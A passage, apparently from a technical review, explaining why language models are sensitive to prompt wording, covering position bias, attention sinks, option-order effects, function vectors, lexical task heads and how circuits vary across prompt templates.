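The number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t + x choose x", and the product peaks at x = t/(eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back for t = 10 and about 285 for t = 30. The peak therefore moves toward earlier text as networks get deeper and toward later text as decay gets stronger. If the whole prompt is shorter than the peak distance, the start of the prompt gets the largest share.

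This curve has a single peak, so it doesn't by itself predict that the middle of a prompt does worst. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, small networks had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. Deeper networks favoured the first item more than shallower ones did. A U-shape, with the middle worst, appeared only in networks that used positional encoding and were trained on data with the answer at the first or last item.

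Other theorists give the architecture a larger role. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual stream and obtains U-shaped profiles at realistic depths, and the first token no longer has to dominate. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the dip is present before training starts, and reports that it deepened over the first 100 training steps. All three theories concern how strongly each position can influence the output, not how often the model answers correctly.

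*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model with no causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions. On long prompts, its accuracy fell as the relevant text was placed farther from the answer, and did not recover when that text was at the start. This is the expected result if the causal mask causes the advantage of early text. However, the test used only 30 samples per position, and the decline appeared only at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more, well beyond the 2,000 on which the model was trained.

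### Competition in a longer prompt

The filler word in the earlier numerical example took attention weight from the other tokens without changing their scores. In a long prompt, many such tokens compete. Suppose a relevant token's score is 4 higher than that of each of n distractors. Its weight is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n)

which is 0.85 with 10 distractors, 0.35 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. To keep half of the weight, the token's lead has to grow as the logarithm of n, from 4.6 at 100 distractors to 6.9 at 1,000. If the distractors score as high as the relevant token, its weight is just 1/(n + 1).

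Real heads only partly follow this arithmetic. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a list of sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence. A softmax formula like the one above, with constants fitted to each head, reproduced the attention of 127 out of 140 heads to within 0.1 on prompts with twelve examples.

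On prompts with eighteen examples, the same constants overestimated attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of heads. One head put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, so it spread a nearly fixed amount across more labels. The scores evidently change as a prompt grows, so the simple calculation only roughly predicts the effect of added text.

### Lost in the middle

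In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, and the effect became known as "lost in the middle".

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models, using 20 documents and placing the right one in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models' curves were still U-shaped, but shallow. The gap was often wider in other languages. For DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic, for example, it was 6.2 points. When DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering,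 their curves became even flatter.

The other 19 documents were drawn at random, which probably makes them easier to ignore than documents on the same subject, so the result doesn't show that the problem is gone from harder tasks. On the long-context benchmark *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was still lowest in the middle when models had to work with missing words or paragraphs. When they had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. *MGAL* attributes this to shallow cues such as repeated words rather than better reading of the middle. The shape of the curve depends on the task as well as the model.

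### Attention sinks

Many heads put much of their attention on a default token, usually the first one in the prompt, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, these made up 99% of heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the sink doesn't depend on meaning. The figure fell to zero when the input was a single token repeated throughout, which gives all positions identical vectors, so the first no longer stands out.

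The first token can attend only to itself, so the rest of the prompt doesn't affect its vector. From an early layer on, a few numbers in that vector become extremely large. As a result, its key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries, while its value vector stays small. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token works as a constant added to the scores, acting as an "attention sink" that absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. Softmax makes a sink necessary because it forces a head to attend somewhere even if nothing in the prompt is relevant. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently, no sinks formed.

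*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains how attending to the first token helps a model keep its vectors distinct. Each attention layer mixes vectors from different positions, and after many layers they could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink, such as the first token, adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. Slowing it should matter more in larger models, and about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong sinks.

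Barbero and colleagues also tested how sinks affect a model's response to rewording. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors at other positions. It spread much more when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. Sinks therefore seem to dampen the effect of small rewordings, although the experiment measured changes in vectors, not in answers. The finding also qualifies the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which counts attention weight and so overstates the first token's influence when a large weight carries little information.

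However, the sink sometimes carries information. Qwen3-4B adds no start token, so the first word of the prompt serves as the sink. Gao and Gao measured the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Setting the first word's value vector to zero in the layers with reader heads lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when every label in the prompt was different, and by 0.03 when labels repeated. Replacing it with the value vector from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. The opening word of a prompt can evidently matter through its role as a sink, but Gao and Gao didn't test whether changing it to a synonym would have a similar effect.

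Separators such as full stops also attract large weights, and some models store information there. A full stop comes after its sentence, so it can collect information from all of it. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer short logic puzzles. They then set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those and set all others to zero. In GPT-2, these tokens were necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of twelve layers. This held in only one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's. A change of punctuation might therefore disturb one model and barely affect another, though setting vectors to zero is much harsher than swapping a colon for a dash.

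### The order of options

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* offers a simple case.

In a 2026 study of option bias, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered "A" for all four orders of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. Two of the three mistakes were close, with a probability of 0.56 for A and 0.44 for the right option.

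Researchers disagree about whether such a preference is for an option's letter or its place in the list. *GYROval* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the letter mattered more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter on 400 legal questions. A preference for the letter "A" could arise in the last layers without any change in attention, but a preference for the first place is harder to explain that way.

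Li and colleagues measured the size of the effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by moving every correct answer to the same letter and comparing accuracy across A, B, C and D. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy differed by 15.3 points between the best and worst letter, and by 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap was 8.1 points, or 1.5 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Larger models can still show the effect. With the same request for reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

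### Example order traced to heads

Gao and Gao traced the effect of example order to particular groups of heads. Their prompts had twelve labelled sentences, six from each class. Shuffling the examples did not change the average margin, but it moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

The reader heads attend more to recent examples. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, which gives the last label roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. Decay with distance could produce this rise, but Gao and Gao did not test what causes it. A second group of 24 heads, which they call brakes, lowers the probability of whichever label came last.

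To test both groups, Gao and Gao replaced the heads' outputs with their averages on 144 new prompts. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then preferred the most recent label. So the brakes make the model less confident on average and less dependent on order. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a similar group raised the margin by 1.90 nats, but removing any single head in it changed the margin by at most 0.12, so a search for one head responsible for order effects would have missed the group.

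*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports a related effect when one example in the prompt is wrong. Models had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, depending partly on its position. The researchers looked for heads that attend heavily to particular positions and whose output changes most when the example there is wrong. Switching off eight of them improved accuracy on such prompts by a relative 11% in Llama-3.2-3B, but by less than 1% in Qwen3-4B. Only four of the top twenty heads in Qwen3-4B were the same for a second task, so the heads that contribute to a position effect on one task may not be the ones that contribute to it on another.

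## The view that wording strengthens or weakens a shared task signal

The correct completion of both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" is Tokyo, but only the first prompt states the task in words. According to one explanation of prompt sensitivity, a model processes both in much the same way. Attention heads in the middle layers write a representation of the task, roughly "name a city", into the residual stream, and later heads use it to retrieve the answer. On this view, a poor wording weakens this task signal or mixes it with the signal for a competing task, so the model fails to retrieve an answer it could give under another wording.

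If this view is right, the same attention heads should be active under different wordings, and strengthening their output should correct the model's answers to some of the prompts that fail.

### Function vectors

The idea grew out of *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. To build a function vector, a researcher runs the model on example prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and adds up the outputs of those heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how adding this sum to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task there. The vector often contains information about which words could be answers, but Todd and colleagues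 found that this information alone wasn't enough to reconstruct the vector.

Function vectors still work well after modest rewording. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models, with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, using a vector from one template on another lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points on plurals, antonyms and past tenses, the tasks where the vectors worked best.

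In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that a larger change of format, from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, produced nearly orthogonal vectors for the same task. They tested the vectors on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of French translation. When such a prompt ended with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised that probability by 56 percentage points. An antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of the answers in those prompts.

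A function vector therefore represents a task together with its format. Guy Davidson and colleagues also found in 2025 that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different attention heads. So function vectors are unlikely to be a signal that all wordings share.

### Lexical task heads

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a representation that instructions and examples share. They used 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, including capitals, antonyms, plurals, translations and the makers of products. Wording strongly affected accuracy. On one set of antonym questions, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

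Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head separately. Some outputs translated into words that describe the task rather than words that answer it. They call the heads that produce them lexical task heads, and identify them as follows:

1. They write a list of words that describe the task. The list for antonyms includes "reverse", "opposing" and "opposite".
2. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of the top ten tokens from its output is on the list.
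3. It qualifies for a prompting style (instructions or examples) if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

These thresholds are lenient, but random tokens would rarely meet them. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ten chosen at random would include one from a list of 20 only about 0.2% of the time.

The clearest example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which seems to write the type of answer that the prompt calls for. On both prompts about Japan, its output translates into "cities" and "towns". On "The company that produces Mini E is", it translates into "companies" and "firms", and on a question about where a national park is, into "countries".

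A head could also produce such words by copying them from the instruction. For "The antonym of push is", two heads favour "Ant" and "ant", which look like the first piece of "antonym". Copying can't explain "cities" after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", because that prompt contains no word for city. The overlap in heads between instructions and examples is therefore important. On average, the two styles shared 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task, counting only prompts the model answered correctly. Related tasks also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. The lexical task heads were largely distinct from the 20 heads that contributed most to function vectors.

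### Moving the signal between prompts

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues patched their outputs into prompts such as "Japan:", which give the model a subject but no task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts so the average would represent the task and not a particular capital. They then multiplied the average by a scaling factor and inserted it into the bare prompt.

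Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from example prompts or from any of five instruction wordings. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. The improvement therefore depends on what the heads output, not just on whether they are active. It ranged from 10% of task performance on some tasks to 90% on others, so Yang and colleagues regard lexical task heads as only part of how a model represents a task.

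The related-task control matters because heads can pass weaker tests without carrying a specific task. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs to add and subtract clock times. Patching one head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but patching from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head evidently carried general context about clock times rather than the operation.

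An added signal also steers the model easily when the prompt is bare, because no other task signal competes with it. When Quirke added a function vector to prompts that left the task open, success on a comparison task rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

Lexical task heads can override a prompt, but apparently only when amplified beyond their normal strength. Yang and colleagues activated heads whose outputs translate into "Python" while a model was completing JavaScript functions. In their printed example, the model continued in JavaScript at a scaling factor of 1. At a moderate factor, it switched to Python 90% of the time, although in the printed example, at a factor of 6, it wrote the Python as comments inside the JavaScript. At a factor of 10, it repeated the word "Python".

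### Weak signals in failed prompts

The patching experiments show that different wordings can produce a common signal. For this signal to explain prompt sensitivity, it must also be weaker when the model fails. Yang and colleagues measured its strength by the norm, or length, of each head's output vector. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads and produced a higher average norm than prompts it got wrong.

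This comparison is between groups of prompts, though, not between two wordings of the same question, so some of the difference could come from the questions themselves. A question about an obscure product might produce both a weak signal and a wrong answer however it is worded.

The signal also grew stronger as Yang and colleagues added examples to the prompt. More lexical task heads became active and their norms rose, and in 14 of the 17 tasks higher norms correlated with higher accuracy. The account predicts this, but anything else inside the model that grows with the number of examples would show the same correlation.

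The repair experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with averages from successful prompts. Scaling up these averages corrected some of the answers, and the share varied by task, but many answers remained wrong even at the best scaling factor. So a stronger task signal can be enough to produce the right answer. But a weak signal may not have caused the original mistake, because amplifying the signal might also compensate for a fault elsewhere.

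Nadaf's results give this view some independent support. Every template contains a word that identifies the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", yet adding a function vector raised accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 points, depending on the model. A prompt can evidently name its task and still give the model too weak a signal. However, Nadaf built each vector by subtracting activations on prompts without examples from activations on prompts with them, so the vector probably also carries information about answer format.

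### From the task to the answer

Yang and colleagues also asked how a task signal leads to an answer. They looked for retrieval heads, whose outputs translate into the answer, such as "Tokyo". They used the same criterion as for lexical task heads, but with the correct answer in place of the word list. Earlier research had found that retrieval heads extract many attributes of a subject. For Japan, these might include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". Yang and colleagues propose that the task signal narrows this set to the attribute that the prompt asks for.

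Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this view. When they scaled up the lexical task heads in failed prompts, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and individual retrieval heads added more to its logit. The signal may change the retrieval heads' queries, which would be Q-composition, or it could act through the MLP layers in between. The results don't distinguish the two because Yang and colleagues measured the retrieval heads' outputs, not their attention.

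The mechanism also seems to work when a question combines two tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Lexical task heads for both "country" and "capital" were active, and activating them recovered 12% to 50% of performance on three such combined tasks.

### Competing tasks

Some failures involve a rival task. Yang and colleagues gave the model this prompt:

"Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:"

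The intended task is to name a product's maker, and the intended answer is "Dodge", the make of the car in *The Blues Brothers*. But "North Korea", given for the Hwasong-6 missile, could be its maker or its country of origin. The model answered "America". In other prompts it gave the name of the film, which suggests that no task signal was strong enough to overcome the simple association between the car and the film.

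To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues put the missile example into prompts about many different products and compared them with control prompts that asked about the same products but used clear examples, such as "Gmail: Google". With the missile example in the prompt, fewer lexical task heads for naming the producer were active, and their outputs were weaker. The heads for naming the country were more strongly active than in the controls.

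They found a similar pattern in a task with lists of numbers. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the rule must be to pick the even number, and the model was right 94% of the time. After [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, the rule could also be to pick the first number, and accuracy fell to 0%. But picking the first number is a reasonable reading of those examples, so it's a stretch to call this a failure. The lexical evidence is also weaker here, because the heads for the even-number rule favour words such as "pair", "duo" and "couple", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as they describe the rule.

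Both experiments at least partly change what the prompt means, so they don't test prompt sensitivity alone. They do show that a model can represent more than one task at a time. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) calls this task superposition and describes it in the outputs of models whose prompts mix examples of several tasks. A rewording with the same meaning could have a similar effect if it strengthened a competing task that the original wording signaled only weakly.

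Opiełka and colleagues found heads that might be involved in such a competition. They selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same task in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In the "salty" example, concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from, but they had little effect on prompts without examples of the task. They seem able to amplify a task that is already present but not to start one. Standard patching did not identify these heads as important for performance, and they barely overlapped with the function vector heads. Whether they overlap with lexical task heads is an open question.

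Examples in a prompt can also favor the intended task by weakening competing ones, and Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* that this is mainly how examples work. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the intended label is "Male", because the vector at the last position contains information relevant to many tasks. Cho and colleagues trained a filter that kept only a few dimensions of this vector. Accuracy on classification tasks rose from near zero to a high level, although the filter added no information about the query.

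They then identified attention heads that filter in a similar way when a prompt contains examples, and called them denoising heads. Removing these heads had the clearest effect when the correct label did not appear among the examples, so the model could not copy it. In Llama 3.2-1B, accuracy in that setting fell from 14.5% to 1.1%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 10.7%.

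Yang and colleagues cite this work as related to theirs, but the two mechanisms differ. Cho and colleagues found the filtering only in prompts with examples. An instruction raised accuracy without any filtering, so filtering can't be the signal that instructions and examples share. Filtering also didn't help with naming capitals, one of the tasks where lexical task heads are easiest to see. Cho and colleagues explain that every country has its own capital, so the model can't discard information about the country without losing the answer.

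### Examples as accumulating evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a mathematical form to the idea that examples gradually strengthen one reading of a prompt. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept c, such as a persona it should imitate, against the alternative that c does not apply. In their formula, the log-odds of c after N examples are

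log o = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. The last term describes steering, in which a researcher adds a vector for the concept to the model's activations with strength m. The probability that the model behaves in line with c is the logistic function of the log-odds, 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), which gives an S-shaped curve. Without steering, the model becomes more likely than not to follow c at

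N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of N. The probability is 2% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. If a rewording lowers b to −5, the probability with 16 examples falls from 50% to 27%, and the model needs 25 examples to get back to 50%. With 64 examples, the probability falls only from 98% to 95%. The same loss of signal has a large effect near the crossover and little effect far from it. This could help explain Sadrieh's finding that the effect of a template depends on the question, since different questions may start at different distances from the crossover.

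Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by varying the number of examples and the strength of steering, but they did not test rewordings. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether it agreed with a new statement. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. But the formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses, and it covers only a choice between a concept and its absence. It also doesn't identify which parts of the network accumulate the evidence.

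Yang and colleagues suggest that the evidence accumulates partly in lexical task heads, since their outputs grow as the prompt gains examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* by taking the whole residual stream vector at the last colon of an example prompt, from a middle layer of Gemma 3 models, and patching it into a prompt without examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy. On the other two, both counting tasks, the models improved with more examples, but the patched vectors did not reproduce this improvement.

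However, the norms of these vectors tended to fall as the number of examples grew, though they rose in some Qwen3 models. This doesn't contradict the norms that Yang and colleagues report, because a residual stream vector contains far more than the outputs of lexical task heads. But it shows that a better task representation need not be a longer vector. A more specific measure might be how far a head's output departs from its average, which *Attention Mean Fields* uses to rank heads.

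In the same experiments, a simple classifier could identify the task from the vectors at most positions in the prompt, but the vectors at only a few positions made the model perform it. A classifier may therefore identify the task from a vector that has no effect on the answer.

### Why a wording would weaken the signal

The method for finding lexical task heads depends on the researchers' choice of words. To check their lists, Yang and colleagues had three commercial language models write new ones, and the new lists identified similar heads. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the particular lists, but the method still assumes that a task signal translates into words. Nadaf found function vectors that produced the right behaviour more than 90% of the time yet translated into incoherent words. A prompt might therefore have strong lexical signals but fail because it lacks something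 that the logit lens can't detect.

Almost all of the tasks also require only a single word or short phrase as an answer, and they are unusually easy to name in one or two words. An instruction to summarise a contract for a worried tenant has no such short name, and its wording might affect many parts of the task separately. The code experiment involves longer outputs, but its signal is just the name of a programming language.

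The account's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why one wording activates the heads less than another. Attention could be the reason. Suppose a lexical task head puts 0.6 of its attention on words that carry information about the task and 0.4 on an attention sink that adds almost nothing. If a rewording lowers the scores of the task words by 1.25 relative to the sink, their share falls to 0.3 and the norm of the head's output halves. The weak signal would then result from the shift in attention, and the two explanations would describe different stages of the same failure. The output could also shrink while attention stays the same, if earlier layers extract less information about the task from the new words. The norms that Yang and colleagues measured would look alike in both cases.

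Comparing two wordings of the same question, one that succeeds and one that fails, would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could patch the lexical task heads' outputs from the successful wording into the failed one without scaling them up. If that corrected the answer, the natural difference in signal would be large enough to explain the failure. Repeating the patch with only the heads' attention weights would show how much of that difference comes from attention.

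## The view that different wordings use different circuits

One view is that a model uses different circuits for different wordings of a prompt, meaning different sets of heads, MLP layers and connections. If two wordings instead produce the same task signal, the model should use the same heads for both. Different circuits might each handle most questions well enough but differ in reliability and fail on different questions. A model could then answer a question correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, even if both are clear.

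The best evidence for this view comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (not the Wu and colleagues who studied position bias). They tested two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks. In their main example, subject-verb agreement, the model must continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb.

### How to find a circuit for one prompt

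Wu and colleagues pair each prompt with an altered one that calls for the opposite answer, such as "The books on the table". They measure M, the probability of verbs that fit the original prompt minus the probability of verbs that fit the altered one. The behaviour they want to explain is the difference

Q = M(original) − M(altered)

To test a circuit, they run the original prompt but hold every connection outside the circuit at its value from the altered prompt. The share of Q that remains is the circuit's faithfulness, and the distance of that share from 1 is its unfaithfulness:

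unfaithfulness = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

Suppose M is 0.4 on the original prompt and −0.2 on the altered one, so Q is 0.6. A circuit that brings M up to 0.28 recovers 0.48 of that 0.6, so its faithfulness is 0.8 and its unfaithfulness is 0.2.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so researchers score each one and keep those with the largest scores. Wu and colleagues shift the input from the altered prompt to the original in 200 small steps and compute

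score = Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is an activation on the connection at step k and gₖ is how strongly a small change in it would affect M at that point. This sum is the activation's conductance, and a connection's score adds up the conductance of all its activations. The standard method, EAP-IG, averages g over all the steps and multiplies the result by the total change in a.

Conductance and EAP-IG give different results when an activation moves unevenly. Suppose it moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and g is 1, 0 and 1, so most of the movement happens where it has no effect. The conductance is 2/3, which is exactly the activation's effect on the output. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average g of 2/3 and gets 10/9, so it would rank this connection above one with a true effect of 1. Wu and colleagues use a similar case to prove that EAP-IG can rank contributions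 in the wrong order even when the output is simply their sum.

A noisy scoring method can make the circuits for two wordings look more different than they are. EAP-IG sometimes finds a noticeably different circuit when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same template. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

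Faithfulness is also unreliable for a single prompt. If Q is 0.01 and a circuit produces 0.06, the circuit's unfaithfulness is 5, even though the outputs differ by only 0.05. Wu and colleagues found that this effect raised unfaithfulness to 20 or more on some prompts.

### Circuits that cluster by template

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They compared circuits by overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Noise is a poor explanation, because it would also have separated prompts within a group.

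Circuits also clustered by template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. For GPT-2 small, the result is weaker on the Mary and John task, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. Average unfaithfulness on that task stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 connections, almost a fifth of the model.

Two circuits with low overlap can still share many more connections than expected by chance. For the agreement prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", the circuits had 712 and 754 connections and an overlap of 0.126, or 164 shared connections. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 17.

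Wu and colleagues tried each circuit on the other prompt. On "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong form by 0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that this circuit pushed the output in the wrong direction, but a circuit that did nothing would also have favoured the wrong form, because everything outside the circuit was held at its value from the altered prompt, which calls for that form. The opposite swap made much less difference. On the senators prompt, the circuit from the teachers prompt favoured the right form by 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the prompt's own circuit.

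These two prompts aren't paraphrases, and neither are the agreement templates in general. There are 15 sentence structures, each in a singular and a plural version. In six of them, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, the noun comes earlier, and attention heads have to move that information to the last position. Any transformer would need partly different connections for these two cases, which may account for much of the split between the groups.

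Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because the task can be written in countless templates. If so, an intervention that works on the templates a researcher has tried might fail on new ones. They suggest that models learn redundant algorithms for different templates, whereas a more compact model would learn only one.

To test whether smaller circuits overlap more across templates, they examined models that earlier researchers had trained on code with most weights forced to zero, which is known to produce smaller circuits. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Average overlap across templates was about 0.37 in two ordinary models and between 0.21 and 0.34 in the sparse ones. In a second task, about what follows "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 to 0.42 in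 the ordinary models and 0.32 to 0.45 in the sparse ones. Overlap across templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the sparser models may simply have reused the same parts for more purposes.

These overlaps are larger than they sound. When two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 0.37, each shares 54% of its connections with the other, so the circuits called "different" here are roughly half the same. Each circuit in this test contained about 5% of all connections, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03.

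### One head, different signals

Franco and colleagues compared circuits more strictly. They counted two connections as the same only if they also carried the same signal, meaning the later head responded to the same direction in the vector. On the task about Mary and John, GPT-2 small's circuits grouped clearly by the order of the two names but not by the surrounding words. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the surrounding words. Evidently, the same rewording can change the circuit in one model and leave it much the same in another of similar size.

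The signals that reach GPT-2 small's late name-copying head in the two orders point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). Listing each circuit's heads would not show this difference, because this head is in both.

The same holds for translation, a much larger change of wording. Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model, mGPT, the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. It reused many components across languages, but often with language-specific signals. Its circuits grouped by name order first and by language second, so reversing the two names changed the circuits more than translating the sentence did. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

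### Instructions and examples

Instructions and examples are even less alike as ways of specifying a task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from both kinds of prompt for about 50 simple tasks. They took each attention head's average output on successful prompts and inserted it into an uninformative prompt, such as one with shuffled answers or irrelevant text. They then built the vector from the 20 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer.

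Instructions and examples shared seven of their top 20 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models (a Jaccard overlap of 0.21) and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models (0.11). By chance, they would share fewer than one on average. But the cutoff at 20 probably exaggerates the difference between them, because the effect of instructions was spread across more heads, so the 25th head might matter nearly as much as the 20th.

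Heads chosen for instructions were more useful for building a vector from examples than heads chosen for examples were for building one from instructions. Adding both vectors to the model usually raised accuracy more than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. Yang and colleagues found that the two styles share 73% of lexical task heads. This doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues' findings, because Yang and colleagues chose heads by the words their outputs translate into, not by their effect on the answer.

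In the same work, the top heads hardly changed between short and long instructions, a smaller result that may be more relevant to prompt sensitivity. Each set of heads reflects an average over the five best instructions for a task, so the comparison could hide differences between individual phrasings. It still suggests that switching from instructions to examples changes the heads far more than rewording an instruction does.

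### Circuits that carry over to other wordings

Subject-verb agreement also provides the clearest evidence against the view. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used only sentences like "The key to the cabinet" to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for whether it is singular or plural, the head in layer 13 carries that signal to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there.

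They measured what they call necessity by replacing the circuit's activations with their averages, which removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. They measured what they call sufficiency by replacing the activations with those from the same sentence with "keys" in place of "key", which moved the preference 83% of the way to what "keys" would produce.

Yao and colleagues then applied the same circuit to other sentence structures:

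| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| No distracting noun | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

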